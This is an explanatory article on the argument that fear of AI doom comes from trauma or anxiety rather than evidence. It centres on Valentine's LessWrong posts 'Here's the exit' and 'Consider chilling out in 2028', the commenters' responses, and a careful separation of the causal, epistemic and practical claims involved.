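# Arguments that belief in AI doom comes from trauma or anxiety rather than evidence

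## Where the argument comes from and what it claims

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that people who fear AI will end the world already carry some pain, anxiety or fear of death, which they attach to AI. Several of these writers once belonged to the group they describe, the rationalist community. This is a loose network of people who met through the website LessWrong and share an interest in clear reasoning and, increasingly, in the dangers of AI.

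People who make this argument want to explain belief in AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely, or likely enough to outweigh other concerns, to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. The usual case for that view starts from the fact that AI companies want to build systems that outdo people at most cognitive work. Nobody has a dependable way to give such a system the aims its makers want (researchers call this the alignment problem), and a system with other aims and superior abilities might be impossible to stop. People who take the case seriously still differ a great deal over the odds, and they call their estimate "p(doom)". Neither this estimate nor the label "doomer" measures how frightened a person is. In the essay *varieties of doom*, a writer who sometimes gave 12% as an answer complains that "p(doom)" combines several different outcomes, and that at some point anything above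 10% came to make a person a "doomer".

### LessWrong and CFAR

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI since the early 2000s, founded LessWrong in 2009. He started it with his essays on reasoning, first published on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays drew a community of readers who met first online and then at meetups. AI was part of the project from the start. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that by 2009 was working on how to make AI safe.

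The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of the same circle. Andrew Critch writes in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* that he founded it in 2011–2012 with Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith. It ran workshops on decision-making that drew on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research into cognitive biases. Smith, who writes as Valentine, says in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that the Singularity Institute was so busy with summer fellows and training camps that it got little research done, and some large donors were losing patience. Moving the training to CFAR let the institute do its research.

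By its own count, CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. It taught people to examine their own thinking, and by December 2016 it was also openly concerned with the end of the world. That month, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Salamon published posts on LessWrong about its new focus on AI safety. After several quiet years, CFAR resumed its mainline workshops in November 2025, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) advertised another for autumn 2026. People who left are not the only ones who suspect that fear did some damage. In a footnote to the 2025 announcement, its author, who had also recruited for MIRI, admits that fear and urgency "helped create tricky dynamics" in that earlier work.

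### The change of mood in 2022

Valentine remembers the community of 2011 as hopeful. People feared AI, but they also talked about training unusually sane and capable people who would spread good sense through one field after another. He writes that this vision decayed and nothing replaced it.

The change that most people on the site noticed came on 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The announcement was an April Fool's joke, but the assessment underneath it was serious. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan, that the right aim is therefore to maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do that is to adopt the attitude of "dying with dignity".

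The emotional point of the post depends on log odds. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, so moving the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% counts as much as moving it from 33% to 50%. Someone who expects to lose can still make measurable progress on this scale, and Yudkowsky proposed that people take pride in that progress and stop letting their feelings depend on a rescue that probably would not come.

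The reply accepts the first two steps, at least for the sake of argument, and disputes only the attitude, which its author found "demotivating and depressing" while granting that other people's minds may work differently. This is an early sign that people in the community could agree on how great the danger was and disagree about how to feel about it.

A second post by Yudkowsky, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", followed a little later. The LessWrong team then examined the site's posts by topic in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). During 2021 none of the site's main topics had made up more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while other topics held steady, and the front page often showed almost nothing but AI.

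Why it happened is less certain. The team, going by impression rather than measurement, credits the two essays and the release at about the same time of PaLM, a large Google language model, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It adds that programmes for recruiting alignment researchers had begun to produce results. This matters for the psychological argument, because a wave of alarm that arrives in the same weeks as striking new AI systems is weak evidence that the alarm has nothing to do with AI.

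AI discussion distresses some readers. One commenter, a non-technical reader in a rural area, told the team that it set off "severe anxiety", that hiding the topic had not kept it out, and that they were considering blocking the whole site. Another said that just seeing such posts was often extremely upsetting. Others who read the same front page reacted differently. One called Yudkowsky's fear paranoid and said they were excited about superintelligence, and another disliked the "doomerism" but thought the problem was real. So something about the reader affects the reaction, but it could be temperament, technical knowledge, trust in Yudkowsky or a view of the evidence just as easily as past trauma.

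The new balance lasted. In a December 2023 feedback thread, *how do you feel about lesswrong these days*, one user said the most obvious change of the past year and a half was the rise of alignment writing, a topic the user had hidden. The user had also lost enthusiasm and wondered how much of that came from a change in themselves and how much from a change in the community. In 2024, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and public communication over its research.

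### Valentine

Valentine, who did the most to bring the trauma explanation to LessWrong readers, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 and left in 2018, before alarm about AI rose. In an earlier version of his LessWrong profile, he writes that by 2012 he had already spent about a decade actively trying to save the world, and that he left CFAR to "seriously purify my mind & being". He says he realised in 2020 that he had been using the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and tried to quit all at once. He describes what he does now as something like a fusion of game theory and Buddhist Tantra.

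In a later profile, Valentine gives his full name, says he was in the rationalist scene from 2011 to late 2018, when he "mostly left", and accepts the label "post-rationalist" to the extent that it means anything. The label loosely describes people who outgrew or abandoned the rationalist community and give more weight to emotion, body and practice. CFAR lists him among its former staff as a senior instructor and co-founder.

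Before he left, probably in 2015, Valentine attended a retreat for Circling, a group practice in which people talk about what they are experiencing with one another in the moment. He was explaining to a facilitator how humanity ignored its real problems. The facilitator said that he didn't follow everything but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered a hug. Valentine began to cry. Looking back, he calls his ideas about the danger sensible and well thought out, but says that underneath them he was "just upset".

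He made the case to LessWrong in "Here's the exit", posted on 21 November 2022, which compares the fixation on doom to an addiction. The post received 178 comments and a net score of 100 points. He returned to the theme in 2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which adds a guess about how fear might build up within a group. He had reached his conclusion about himself in 2020, two years before "Death with Dignity", so he recognised in other people's alarm something he believed he had already found in his own. His account of his own mind, which he gave after changing his life, may not fit other people.

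### Two meanings of trauma

"Trauma" has a narrow sense and a wide one, and the argument changes a good deal depending on which a reader has in mind.

Clinicians reserve the word "trauma" for the lasting effects of serious threat or harm. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual ties post-traumatic stress disorder to exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person may have suffered the event, witnessed it, learned that it happened to someone close, or dealt with its details repeatedly at work, as paramedics do. News and films do not count unless watching them is part of the job, so reading frightening forecasts about AI at home would not qualify. The diagnosis also requires symptoms, such as intrusive memories, avoidance and a body that stays on alert, that last more than a month and cause real distress or difficulty.

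The writers in this debate draw on a different literature, that of body-focused therapy. Valentine refers to two of its best-known figures, Peter Levine and Gabor Maté. Levine, who developed a treatment called Somatic Experiencing, holds that an overwhelming event readies the body to fight or flee, and that if the person can do neither, the nervous system stays in that state long after the danger has gone. His treatment directs attention to bodily sensations a little at a time so that the arousal can subside. Maté, a Canadian physician, defines trauma as what happens inside a person as a result of events, and he includes quiet injuries, such as a child's unmet need for closeness, as well as violent ones. LessWrong writers use the word more broadly still, for nearly any old pain that a person still avoids feeling. Valentine's example is an infant whose mother would not hold it.

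The wide sense makes the argument easier to believe but less informative. Almost everyone reaches adulthood with some pain of this sort, including the many people who never think about AI, so its presence cannot explain why only some people dread AI. The explanation would have to be a difference in how much pain people carry, what kind it is, or how they came to attach it to AI. The narrow sense would give a more precise claim that researchers could check against clinical records or interviews, but these writers do not usually make that claim.

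### Four claims

People who say that AI doom "is really trauma" may mean any of several things, and so may those who object. Four claims need separating:

1. The fear does not come from the evidence. A person's dread about AI has its source in something else, even if reading about AI sets it off.
2. The fear produces the belief, or inflates it. Without the fear, the same person would think doom less likely.
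3. The belief therefore deserves less weight than it would otherwise get, from other people and from the believer.
4. People should attend to the feeling before they attend to the problem.

Claims 1 and 2 are about causes, and psychology could in principle settle them. Claim 3 is about how to reason, and claim 4 is about what to do. None of the four is a claim that AI is safe, which is the object-level question, about AI itself rather than the people who discuss it. Valentine, for one, says he thinks there is "a real concern".

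Each claim can be true even if the next is false. For example, a woman whose childhood home burned down might lie awake in her rented flat, afraid of a fire.

Her dread may come from the old fire even though her belief about the risk comes from evidence. An electrician has told her that the wiring is poor and put the risk of fire at one in fifty a year. She believes exactly that, and so does her flatmate, who sleeps well. In that case, claim 1 is true of her and claim 2 is false.

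Suppose instead that dread caused her belief. She was certain the wiring was bad on the day she moved in, before anyone had looked. Then the electrician opened the wall and found scorched cable. Claim 2 is true of how she formed her belief, but claim 3 fails because the cable is scorched regardless of why she suspected it, so nobody should discount the belief now.

Or perhaps no electrician has ever inspected the wiring, and she has predicted a fire every winter for ten years. Her neighbours are then right to give her warnings little weight, which is claim 3. But claim 4, that she should begin with therapy, does not follow, because an inspection takes an afternoon and might settle the question.

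Claim 4 can also be true when the other three are false. If the kitchen is on fire and she is too panicked to find the door, she should calm down first, even though her fear fits the facts.

People arguing about AI often treat support for one of these claims as support for another. The technical case for AI doom bears on claim 3 but not on claim 1, since the case could be sound and a particular reader's dread could still have begun decades before they read it. Someone's account of a miserable childhood gives at most a little support to claim 1, and it leaves open whether that person's p(doom) would have been lower after a happy one.

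## Pain turned outward and held in place like an addiction

Valentine's November 2022 post "Here's the exit" proposes a way that an old pain could turn into dread about AI and keep that dread going for years. He had watched the talk of doom on LessWrong intensify that year, and he was writing to people who wanted to stop dwelling on it but didn't know how. He says he was in that position in 2015 and 2016, the worst of his time among rationalists, and got out only by breaking down, with "a brush with severe depression and suicide" along the way.

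He calls the fixation a game, meaning something like a virtual-reality game whose players no longer remember plugging in. When a commenter pointed out that the word already has a technical meaning on LessWrong, from game theory, he replied that he had forgotten.

### How pain becomes dread about AI

Valentine explained the mechanism most clearly in the comments, when Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, asked him how recognising the supposed illusion was related to healing trauma. Valentine's answer starts with a pain inside the person, which can be any sensation that the person's mind and body treat as intolerable. His model throughout is the alcoholic, whose pain might be a feeling of inadequacy.

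Valentine describes a habit that forms around the pain, a mental program whose one instruction is to distract from the pain. Some people do this with alcohol. Valentine thinks that rationalists do it with hard thinking, because someone absorbed in an argument loses touch with their body, which is where they would otherwise feel the pain. On LessWrong they often think about AI, modelling the situation and working out strategies. One reader added that they distracted themselves by taking in huge amounts of information, and that reading and listening could cover up a person's own thoughts just as well.

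The distraction does not remove the pain, so the person still feels some of it. By then their attention has turned outward to AI, and they take whatever they feel to be about AI. Attaching a feeling to something that did not cause it is called displacement (Valentine calls it "projecting"). The new worry prompts more thinking, which brings some relief. But the original pain remains, so the person needs relief again.

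A programmer might have felt worthless since he was a boy and avoid noticing it. One evening his chest tightens. He has just read about a new AI model, so he assumes that the model is what frightens him, and he spends three hours reading forecasts. Reading keeps him alert and busy, and the tightness fades. By bedtime he has revised his own forecast, but he still feels worthless. The next evening his chest tightens again, and because he has learned that reading forecasts relieves it, he reads more of them. He sincerely says that the forecasts scare him, and every evening gives him another reason to think so, though the forecasts might still be right.

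People drink to feel less, so it seems odd that anyone could be addicted to reading that everyone will die. One answer in Valentine's post is that the fear can be exciting. When he was deepest in it, everything felt "epic", and even the way CFAR dealt with garbage at its workshops seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive. He gives another answer in the comments, where he says that some alcoholics seek out people and situations that upset them in familiar ways. They know how to drink that kind of upset away, and they would rather trigger it themselves than wait for the buried pain to surface. A person might seek out alarming news about AI for the same reason.

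Both answers describe behaviour that most people have seen in somebody. But together they allow a thought to count as the drug whether it soothes or upsets the person, so nearly any pattern of thinking about AI would fit.

Valentine also describes what the fear does to the body. He says fight-or-flight energy has two built-in outlets, activation and collapse. Activation is a thrilling state in which everything matters. In collapse, he remembers thinking that it was all too much, that he might not even be relevant, and that "maybe we're just doomed". He also mentions a third response, a kind of self-holding, which people are not born with and have to develop. If he is right about collapse, people who say "we're doomed" are sometimes expressing exhaustion rather than making a forecast. A person in that state could move from wanting to save the world to thinking it is lost, and back again, without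 learning anything new about AI.

Valentine says that stopping feels worse before it feels better, because withdrawal brings back the sensation the habit was covering. He adds that people who look inward for the fear often go blank, and he treats the blankness as part of the pattern, which makes his account harder to test.

One commenter doubted the theory of addiction behind Valentine's argument. They thought addiction comes mostly from habits and feedback loops, and sometimes from physical dependence, and doesn't require an intolerable sensation. If the commenter is right, someone could get hooked on AI news much as people get hooked on any feed that occasionally delivers something startling. Valentine would then have correctly noticed the compulsion but wrongly attributed it to underlying pain.

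### Why AI, and why pain

Many people have old pain, but Valentine thinks his readers' pain settles on AI because they are clever. He argues that a powerful mind can build "internal structures" that take it over. Someone with such a mind then sees the same thing in the outside world, as a machine intelligence that escapes control, which is why he tells his readers, "You're looking at your own internal AI risk."

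This is an analogy, and there is a more ordinary explanation. His readers were spending time on a website whose founder had been writing about dangerous AI since before the site existed. A person with free-floating dread who spent their evenings there would probably attach it to AI, whether or not they had ever lost control of their own thoughts.

One commenter's history fits the more ordinary explanation. They had gone through their doomsday worries in their teens and twenties, long before anyone around them took AI seriously, and had expected nuclear war or environmental collapse instead. Over a decade or two they came to accept that the root of these worries was their own mortality. This is what displacement would predict, since the same feeling attached itself to whatever threat was prominent at the time. But knowing that one will die is hardly a trauma, even in the wide sense of the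 word.

To show that the pain exists, Valentine asks readers to consider how people react to news of a shooting. Some are saddened while others fall apart, even though they heard about the same event in much the same way. He concludes that the difference lies in what each person makes the event mean and what hidden pain it activates.

He is right that the difference must lie somewhere in the people, but it need not be hidden pain. One of them may have a child at a similar school, or may simply be more easily upset. People also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, whereas everyone agrees that the shooting happened. After reading the same essay, one person may put the chance at 2% and another at 60%. The second will usually be more upset, and the higher estimate is enough to explain why, without looking to their childhood.

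Another commenter offered different evidence, saying it should "raise some eyebrows" that the people most scared of advanced AI were also the most scared of nobody developing it. Someone else asked whether this was true and pointed out that, if it was, it would have an innocent explanation, because both fears grow with how capable a person expects the technology to be. In the Second World War, the people who thought it vital to build the atomic bomb first may well have been much the same people who thought it terribly dangerous, since both groups believed it would work.

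The same pattern can appear without trauma. A commenter who had not seen it happen with AI knew two people who spiralled over the environment. In the commenter's view, both had anxiety, panic attacks or something similar for ordinary mental-health reasons, and the environment worked as "camouflage". A person who feels terrible while their life is going well could decide to see a doctor, but it is more flattering to believe that they care so much about the planet that its fate weighs on them more than their own daily life does. They then leave the actual problem untreated, and every climate news report can hurt them.

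This is a friend's diagnosis at second hand, so it proves little. In it, as in Valentine's account, the feeling comes first and the cause gets attached later, but it involves no buried pain or addiction. Someone could accept that people displace their anxiety onto AI and still think Valentine is wrong about where the anxiety comes from.

Distress can also follow from the belief. One reader accepted that Valentine had played an "addictive fear game" and asked whether he thought the reader had too, and how anyone could tell. A reply pointed to "Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles", an essay by Anna Salamon, another of CFAR's founders. Over twelve years, Salamon had talked with what she calls "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI might soon transform or end the world. She guesses that this often disrupts a person more than losing a childhood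 religion. Some stopped believing that they were allowed to rest. Some agonised over buying a cup of hot cocoa because the money could now go to something important. Others went to the beach only because it was on their to-do list as a way to avoid burning out.

The person who cited Salamon thought that these people were in the fear game, and they clearly were not doing well. In Salamon's description, however, their trouble began after they encountered the idea. Valentine could answer that the idea brought up older pain, and for some of them it may have. But anyone who believed that the money spent on a cocoa might help save the world would find it hard to enjoy the cocoa, even if they had had a happy childhood.

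### The minutes test

Valentine gives readers a way to check themselves. He writes that "you are not perceiving reality accurately" if your body's emergency systems are running in response to some issue, with raised blood pressure and quick breathing, but your survival does not depend on anything you do in the next few minutes.

He reasons that fight-or-flight prepares the body to deal with an attacker, but a person reading about AI is sitting in a chair with no attacker present. When he tells people who are stressed about AI that they are hallucinating, he means that their bodies are reacting to something that is not in the room. He adds that their thoughts about a future problem may still be correct.

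One reader, who asked for a "boring" version of the post and then wrote it, reached nearly the same advice without invoking trauma. The reader argued that emotions are older than reason, and that the emotional part of the brain prepares the body to fight or run even when a problem has no immediate physical solution. This does harm when it happens too often, so the reader advised calming down. If so, anyone might fail the minutes test. People's hearts pound before exams and job interviews, and nobody infers past trauma from that. A failed test can therefore show that someone's body is reacting to a distant danger as if it were near, but it can't show why.

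Another commenter challenged the test with a puzzle. In it, you are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 codes at one second each would take nearly 28 hours. Nothing you do in the next few minutes decides whether you live, but you are still in mortal danger and would be right to think so.

A second case in the same comment involved a bomb. Someone replied to both cases that emergency mobilisation means the literal physical reaction to someone coming at you with a spear or a claw. The danger in both cases is real, but a pounding heart does not help you find a bomb or guess a code. Resolute problem-solving does help, but a person who cannot tell that they are panicking will have trouble doing it.

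The reply is right about what would help, but it doesn't support Valentine's claim that the frightened person misperceives reality, because the prisoner in the locked room perceives it accurately. The prisoner is mistaken only if a racing heart counts as a kind of belief, such as "there is an attacker in here". It is at least as natural to treat it as the body preparing for effort, which requires no belief about attackers. A woman who waits a week for a biopsy result, and whose heart races whenever the phone rings, fails the minutes test every day of that week. She may be making herself miserable for no benefit, but she has no false belief about the lump.

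The test identifies a reaction that probably isn't helping, but it is a poor guide to whether the person's beliefs are true. Someone who misreads a chart and calmly concludes that humanity has two years left will pass, while an engineer whose hands are shaking after finding a serious flaw in a safety system will fail.

### What Valentine says about the risk itself

Valentine insists more than once that he is not saying AI risk is unreal. He writes that the usual arguments for it "might very well be perfectly correct". He mentions the argument that competitors race each other into cutting corners, and orthogonality, the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Near the end of the post he says that there is "a real thing" and that there is something to do about it.

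In other lines he seems to claim more than that. He writes that anyone terrified of the world ending is living in "a kind of mental illusion". He tells people who feel stressed about AI, "Y'all are hallucinating." He says that readers pretend their pain is about this external thing, and promises them that it isn't. He calls the game "OMG AI risk is real!!!" and says that it works partly by making the risk seem absolutely real.

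Much of this is consistent if the illusion is the bodily sense of being under attack now. In the comments he told Ngo that the fear fuels an illusion and that he had never meant to call the fear itself one. On that reading, a person could be right about the long-run danger from AI but mistaken in feeling under attack now.

The remark about clever readers does not fit this reading. In it, Valentine explains why AI *looks like such a threat* to them, and how threatening AI looks is a matter of belief. If AI looks threatening because of something in the reader's own mind, the reader's estimate of the danger is suspect too. So here he does argue that the fear inflates the belief, whatever he says elsewhere. He also tells readers that they are almost certainly in no position to see the real problem clearly or to know what to do about it. The gentler reading is easier to defend, and he may have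 intended it, but a careful reader could still conclude that he was calling their worries about AI imaginary.

Valentine is also inconsistent about whom he is describing. His line "You have to live in a kind of mental illusion" covers everyone who is terrified. Yet when a reader said that the description did not fit them, he cheerfully replied that the post wasn't written for them or, he expected, for "a lot of (most?) people here". The reader wished they had known this sooner, and thought that moving one bolded paragraph to the top would have saved everybody time. Another user later called the exchange slightly like a bait-and-switch. This user said that Valentine had made an astoundingly confident claim about every reader and then, when criticised, described it as an invitation to those who recognised themselves.

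One calm, well-informed believer in doom would disprove a claim about everyone who believes in it, and one terrified reader with good reasons for the terror would disprove a claim about everyone who is terrified. Such counterexamples don't disprove a claim about "people like this", but that claim needs evidence that there are many such people, or at least some way of identifying them.

### Readers who recognised themselves

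People argued about "Here's the exit" far more than its score suggests. On GreaterWrong (2022), another site for reading LessWrong, it has 180 comments. A post on utilitarianism and egalitarianism published within an hour of it has a slightly higher score but only 16 comments.

Several people who replied saw themselves in the description. One, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said it had a lot in common with how they used to operate, and that the advice would have been "tremendously good" for their own wellbeing and for whether their actions helped or harmed the world.

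Another reader had spent a great deal of time brooding over AI strategy as a form of escapism, and said that learning not to was a key step towards making progress on the problem. This fits Valentine's view of the brooding as an escape, but in this reader's case the company they kept was part of what held it in place. The post would have frightened them back then, because much of their security among other people depended on being the sort of person who brooded about AI. Looking inward rarely freed them. It helped more to become socially secure in other ways and to notice that their general approach to life was hurting them.

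Some reports were much darker. One person had been "spiraling really badly" in 2018, believed they had escaped by luck, and wished the post had existed then. Another had come to the community in vulnerable circumstances and suffered major clinical distress that fixated on ideas they encountered there. They stressed that rationalist culture had not caused the distress, but that for someone already in agony, some of these ideas could act as a catalyst for a psychotic breakdown.

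These accounts are good evidence that the pattern Valentine describes exists, at least as people experience it, but weaker evidence that fear had strengthened anyone's belief in the danger. If dread had been sustaining the first reader's belief, the belief should have weakened when the dread subsided, and it did not. Perhaps it survived out of habit, or because their friends shared it. The simpler explanation is that this person's reasons for believing in the risk were separate from their emotional state.

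A further complication comes from a reader whose fear began at age five, when they understood what death meant. For about five years, the thought that they, everyone they loved and eventually the whole universe would end sometimes incapacitated them completely, and at other times they could hold it off only with distraction. They tried to believe the consolations offered by the adults they confided in, but couldn't. This is an early wound with a habit of distraction built around it, and it came long before any worry about AI, but the thought that caused it was true. They escaped the fear mostly by learning to choose not to think about death, and later by thinking about it abstractly, which is close to the opposite of what Valentine recommends.

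### Readers who believe without the fear

Others held the belief but had none of the symptoms. One, who offered themselves as a "negative data point", said their inner experience was "not even a little" like the one in the post, yet they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another agreed, and said they were not drawn to stories about saving the world. They would much rather build new things than prevent disasters, and were disappointed that reality did not match their taste in literature.

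A third reader had the opposite worry, that feeling so little about the risk might mean they were lying to themselves about believing in it. When they tried picturing the end of the world, they felt something closer to "calm meditative sadness" than to panic. This reader also thought that people around them were becoming convinced of shorter timelines without enough evidence. But they did not know whether the cause was psychological, as Valentine held, or whether the problem was so hard that few people could add anything useful to it.

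One reader found the doom game fun and said it gave them motivation and confidence. Another was offended and said they wanted to keep the people they loved from dying, and that no game or broken addiction mechanism was involved.

People can be mistaken about their own feelings, and Valentine's theory says that the people he describes often are. To his credit, he did not use this to dismiss the reader who reported a negative data point. But once he accepted that some people believe in doom without being driven by such pain, he could no longer treat the belief alone as a sign of that pain. A stranger who says that AI will probably kill us may be trying to escape old pain or may just have found an argument convincing, and we can't tell which from what they say about AI.

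### The narrower claim and the typical-mind objection

A commenter, gjm, said he would have found Valentine's post very valuable if it had said that *some* people may feel strongly about AI because of an emotional or physical pain unrelated to AI, given reasons, and offered readers some ways to find out whether this was true of them. He found it very plausible that such pain drives at least some of the terror, and that many people on LessWrong would benefit from paying more attention to their bodies. He objected that Valentine had instead told everyone who was terrified that they were living in an illusion.

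Several people in the thread said that gjm's version was true of them, which nearly establishes it. But it is a small claim. It leaves open whether "some" means one worried person in fifty or half of them. It is also about how strongly people feel, so it could be true of every frightened reader on the site without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

The longest criticism made the same point much more forcefully, accusing Valentine of the typical mind fallacy, the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. The critic wrote that Valentine had noticed an error he had been making for years, then presumed that everybody else was making it too and was as blind to it as he had been. In the critic's view, some people just don't have the flaw. The critic compared Valentine's reasoning to the television programme *MythBusters* leaping from "we couldn't recreate it" to "it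 never happened", and to a colour-blind person who cannot see that there are colours they cannot see.

The critic also thought the essay manipulative and went through it line by line. Valentine opens by saying that it is rude to name the game and that he will name it anyway, which the critic read as casting himself as the brave one who sees what others don't. He says that he respects people's right to keep playing, which assumes that they are playing. When he says that an idea may be too opaque for the reader "just yet", he implies that anyone who disagrees will come round if they keep listening. Another reader called the style hypnotic and said that the same essay could be aimed at any topic people care about. Another does trauma work and already limits their exposure to talk of AI risk, so they might have been expected to like the essay, but they skimmed it, felt awful and frozen, and stopped.

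These complaints about style show that the post may have hurt some of the people it was meant for, but a manipulative essay can still be right about the people it describes. The charge of typical mind fallacy is more damaging because it concerns the evidence. Valentine is generalising from his own life and from people around him, whose behaviour he probably interpreted using the explanation that had helped him. His critics can make the same mistake. Someone who has never lost sleep over AI may find it hard to believe that others have, and one reader outside the community did ask whether people were really having mental breakdowns over it.

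The critic who wrote the longest reply also thought the problem was real. They wrote that it affects "Lots Of Humans", that many people on LessWrong needed the core message, and that the message might need to come with a shock. They counted the minutes test among the parts well worth considering. Ngo agreed that many rationalists have their emergency systems running in ways that are bad for long-term decisions. He objected only to the all-or-nothing framing and the order in which Valentine wanted people to do things. So Valentine's critics mostly accepted that the pattern exists, but disputed how many people it covers and how much it explains.

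### The poll

One commenter ran a poll in the thread to find out how common the pattern was, asking readers whether their own experience resonated with what they thought Valentine was describing. Each answer was a separate comment, and readers voted by marking their agreement with one. The commenter asked them not to use the disagree button, so that the number of voters on each answer would give the count.

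Whatever the tally, it would be weak evidence about people who fear AI in general. The voters had opened a post called "Here's the exit" and read on into a very long argument underneath it. Those who found the post irrelevant had less reason to get that far, and at least one person who found it upsetting had decided not to read it properly. The question was also so loose that a reader who had once overworked for a cause could answer yes, as could one who lay awake every night thinking about extinction, although only the second has the dread that Valentine was trying to explain. Voters were not asked how likely they thought doom was, so the results could not show whether those who recognised themselves gave higher odds than those who didn't.

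The reader who had asked whether they too were in the fear game suggested a better approach. They said that a heart that speeds up at the thought of AI is not conclusive either way, but that Valentine could probably list a dozen such signs. People could then report which ones they had, and their answers would provide population statistics.

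## How shared fear could grow in a group

"Here's the exit" describes a habit that one person could keep up without frightening anyone else, so it doesn't explain why LessWrong as a whole grew gloomier. Valentine offered a possible explanation in June 2025, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suspects that the talk there may keep getting darker whatever happens. He asks LessWrong to reconsider its focus on doom if January 2028 feels much like the summer of 2025.

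Valentine's parents told him that every generation had its own terror about the end of the world. When they were young, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century. By the time others were worrying about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, climate change and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, his parents felt they had heard it all before. His father thought these scares came from a fear of death that people could not face, and that people in this state needed the problem to be world-ending more than they needed anyone to solve it. Valentine now doubts that fear of death explains all of it, but he thinks his father was partly right.

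The list of past fears shows that people repeatedly expect disaster, but it is poor evidence that they were wrong each time. Nothing happened when the Mayan calendar ended. But programmers spent years repairing software before 2000 and governments passed clean-air laws, which may have prevented some of the feared harm, and the climate is still warming.

### Distress from before language

Valentine then asks his readers to suppose that many very clever people carry a pain from before they could speak. His shorthand for it is "Mommy wouldn't hold me", though he means an age before a child has any idea of a mother, of objects that still exist when out of sight, or of one moment following another. An older child can blame a hurt on something, such as a dog that bit him, but an infant can't. Valentine thinks the infant's pain may instead become a lasting part of how reality itself looks to the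 person.

In the 2022 post, someone feels bad one evening and blames AI. In this case, by contrast, the person has no separate bad feeling to notice, because the whole world has always looked horrifying to them.

An infant in pain cries so that someone will hold it. Valentine imagines that the infant is in some sense still crying inside the adult, projecting its horror onto the world and using everything the adult has learned to convey that horror to others. On LessWrong, it would do this through arguments and forecasts about AI.

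Other people with the same kind of pain hear this and agree that it is horrid and terrifying. To the infant, their agreement feels a bit like an answer. But nobody has held it, so it cries louder, and the others, in the same position, do too.

Suppose a man writes to a group chat at midnight that he doubts his daughter will live to twenty. Six friends reply that they think so too, and that they can't sleep either. He feels less alone for an hour, but his friends have only agreed with his forecast, and none has asked how he is. By the weekend he feels as bad as before. Everyone in the chat now accepts what he said, so saying it again would get little response. He writes instead that she may not live to ten, and describes how it will happen. Unlike these friends, the facilitator who once offered Valentine a hug responded to his distress and left his theory alone.

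Valentine says that, to an observer, people in this process appear to be building a consensus on doom, framing it in ever worse ways and dwelling on how hopeless it is. In Valentine's view, they can't see this themselves because they can't step outside their pain.

Valentine also thinks the process is self-protecting, and compares it to a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. When somebody suggests that the group's fear has an emotional source, the group replies that the danger from AI is real, which may well be true, and treats that as settling the matter. To people in this state, talk of feelings seems to make the danger smaller, which is the opposite of what they want, so they reject it. He worries that the inner child may be using a real problem "as a microphone", choosing words for their effect rather than their truth.

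Valentine's evidence is mainly the tone of the discussion, which strikes him as excited and transfixed, and his memory of rationalist parties in the 2010s. Conversations there often drifted to infinite torture, Roko's Basilisk, or Boltzmann brains. Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it. Boltzmann brains are minds that form briefly through chance fluctuations of matter, with false memories. Valentine considers most of these subjects irrelevant at best, and asks what it would matter if he were a Boltzmann brain.

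That is some evidence that people at those parties enjoyed horror, but people who like puzzles also like strange ones, and plenty of contented people watch horror films. It is not evidence about anyone's infancy. The hypothesis is also unusually hard to check against anyone's life, because nobody remembers being three months old. Memories of a happy or miserable childhood come from later years, so they neither contradict the hypothesis nor support it.

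Some comments on the post fit poorly with its argument. One commenter, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that had spread widely that spring, said his forecasts had recently lengthened and that this was "really nice, psychologically". If he needed the situation to be dire, he should not have welcomed good news. Another commenter thought they were grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the site, yet expected dangerous AI much later than most. Valentine counted this as only a little evidence against him. He answered that most trauma doesn't turn people into AI doomers, just as most trauma doesn't turn people into alcoholics. In his view, becoming a doomer takes a particular combination of trauma, ways of coping and opportunities, and he suspects that LessWrong has long attracted people with that combination.

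That is a fair answer to the question of why most unhappy people never think about AI. It would be better if he had said which kind of trauma he meant, because without that he can dismiss anyone who has been through trauma but is optimistic about AI as having had the wrong kind.

A later comment by Valentine also makes it harder to explain why the crying would get louder. He says people can't stay actively scared and useful for years, and that he thinks "they go numb and adjust instead". This may well be true, but numb people do not obviously raise their voices. He could say that numbness is why each message has to be stronger than the last. But a frightened community might go quiet instead, and his account allows for that too.

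### A sound that seems to rise forever

A friend of Valentine's compared the talk about AI to a Shepard tone, an auditory illusion. Several notes an octave apart play at once and slide upwards together. As the highest note fades out, a new low note fades in. After one octave the sound is the same as at the start, but the listener hears it rising the whole time, and this can continue indefinitely.

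Valentine expects people in 2028 to say that timelines turned out a little longer than they thought, but that AI able to match humans is now just around the corner. He predicts that as each forecast's date approaches, a new forecast will replace it. The reasons for the change will always seem sensible, he says, and every year will feel more urgent than the last. He says he is describing how people talk about the threat, and does not deny that AI has advanced.

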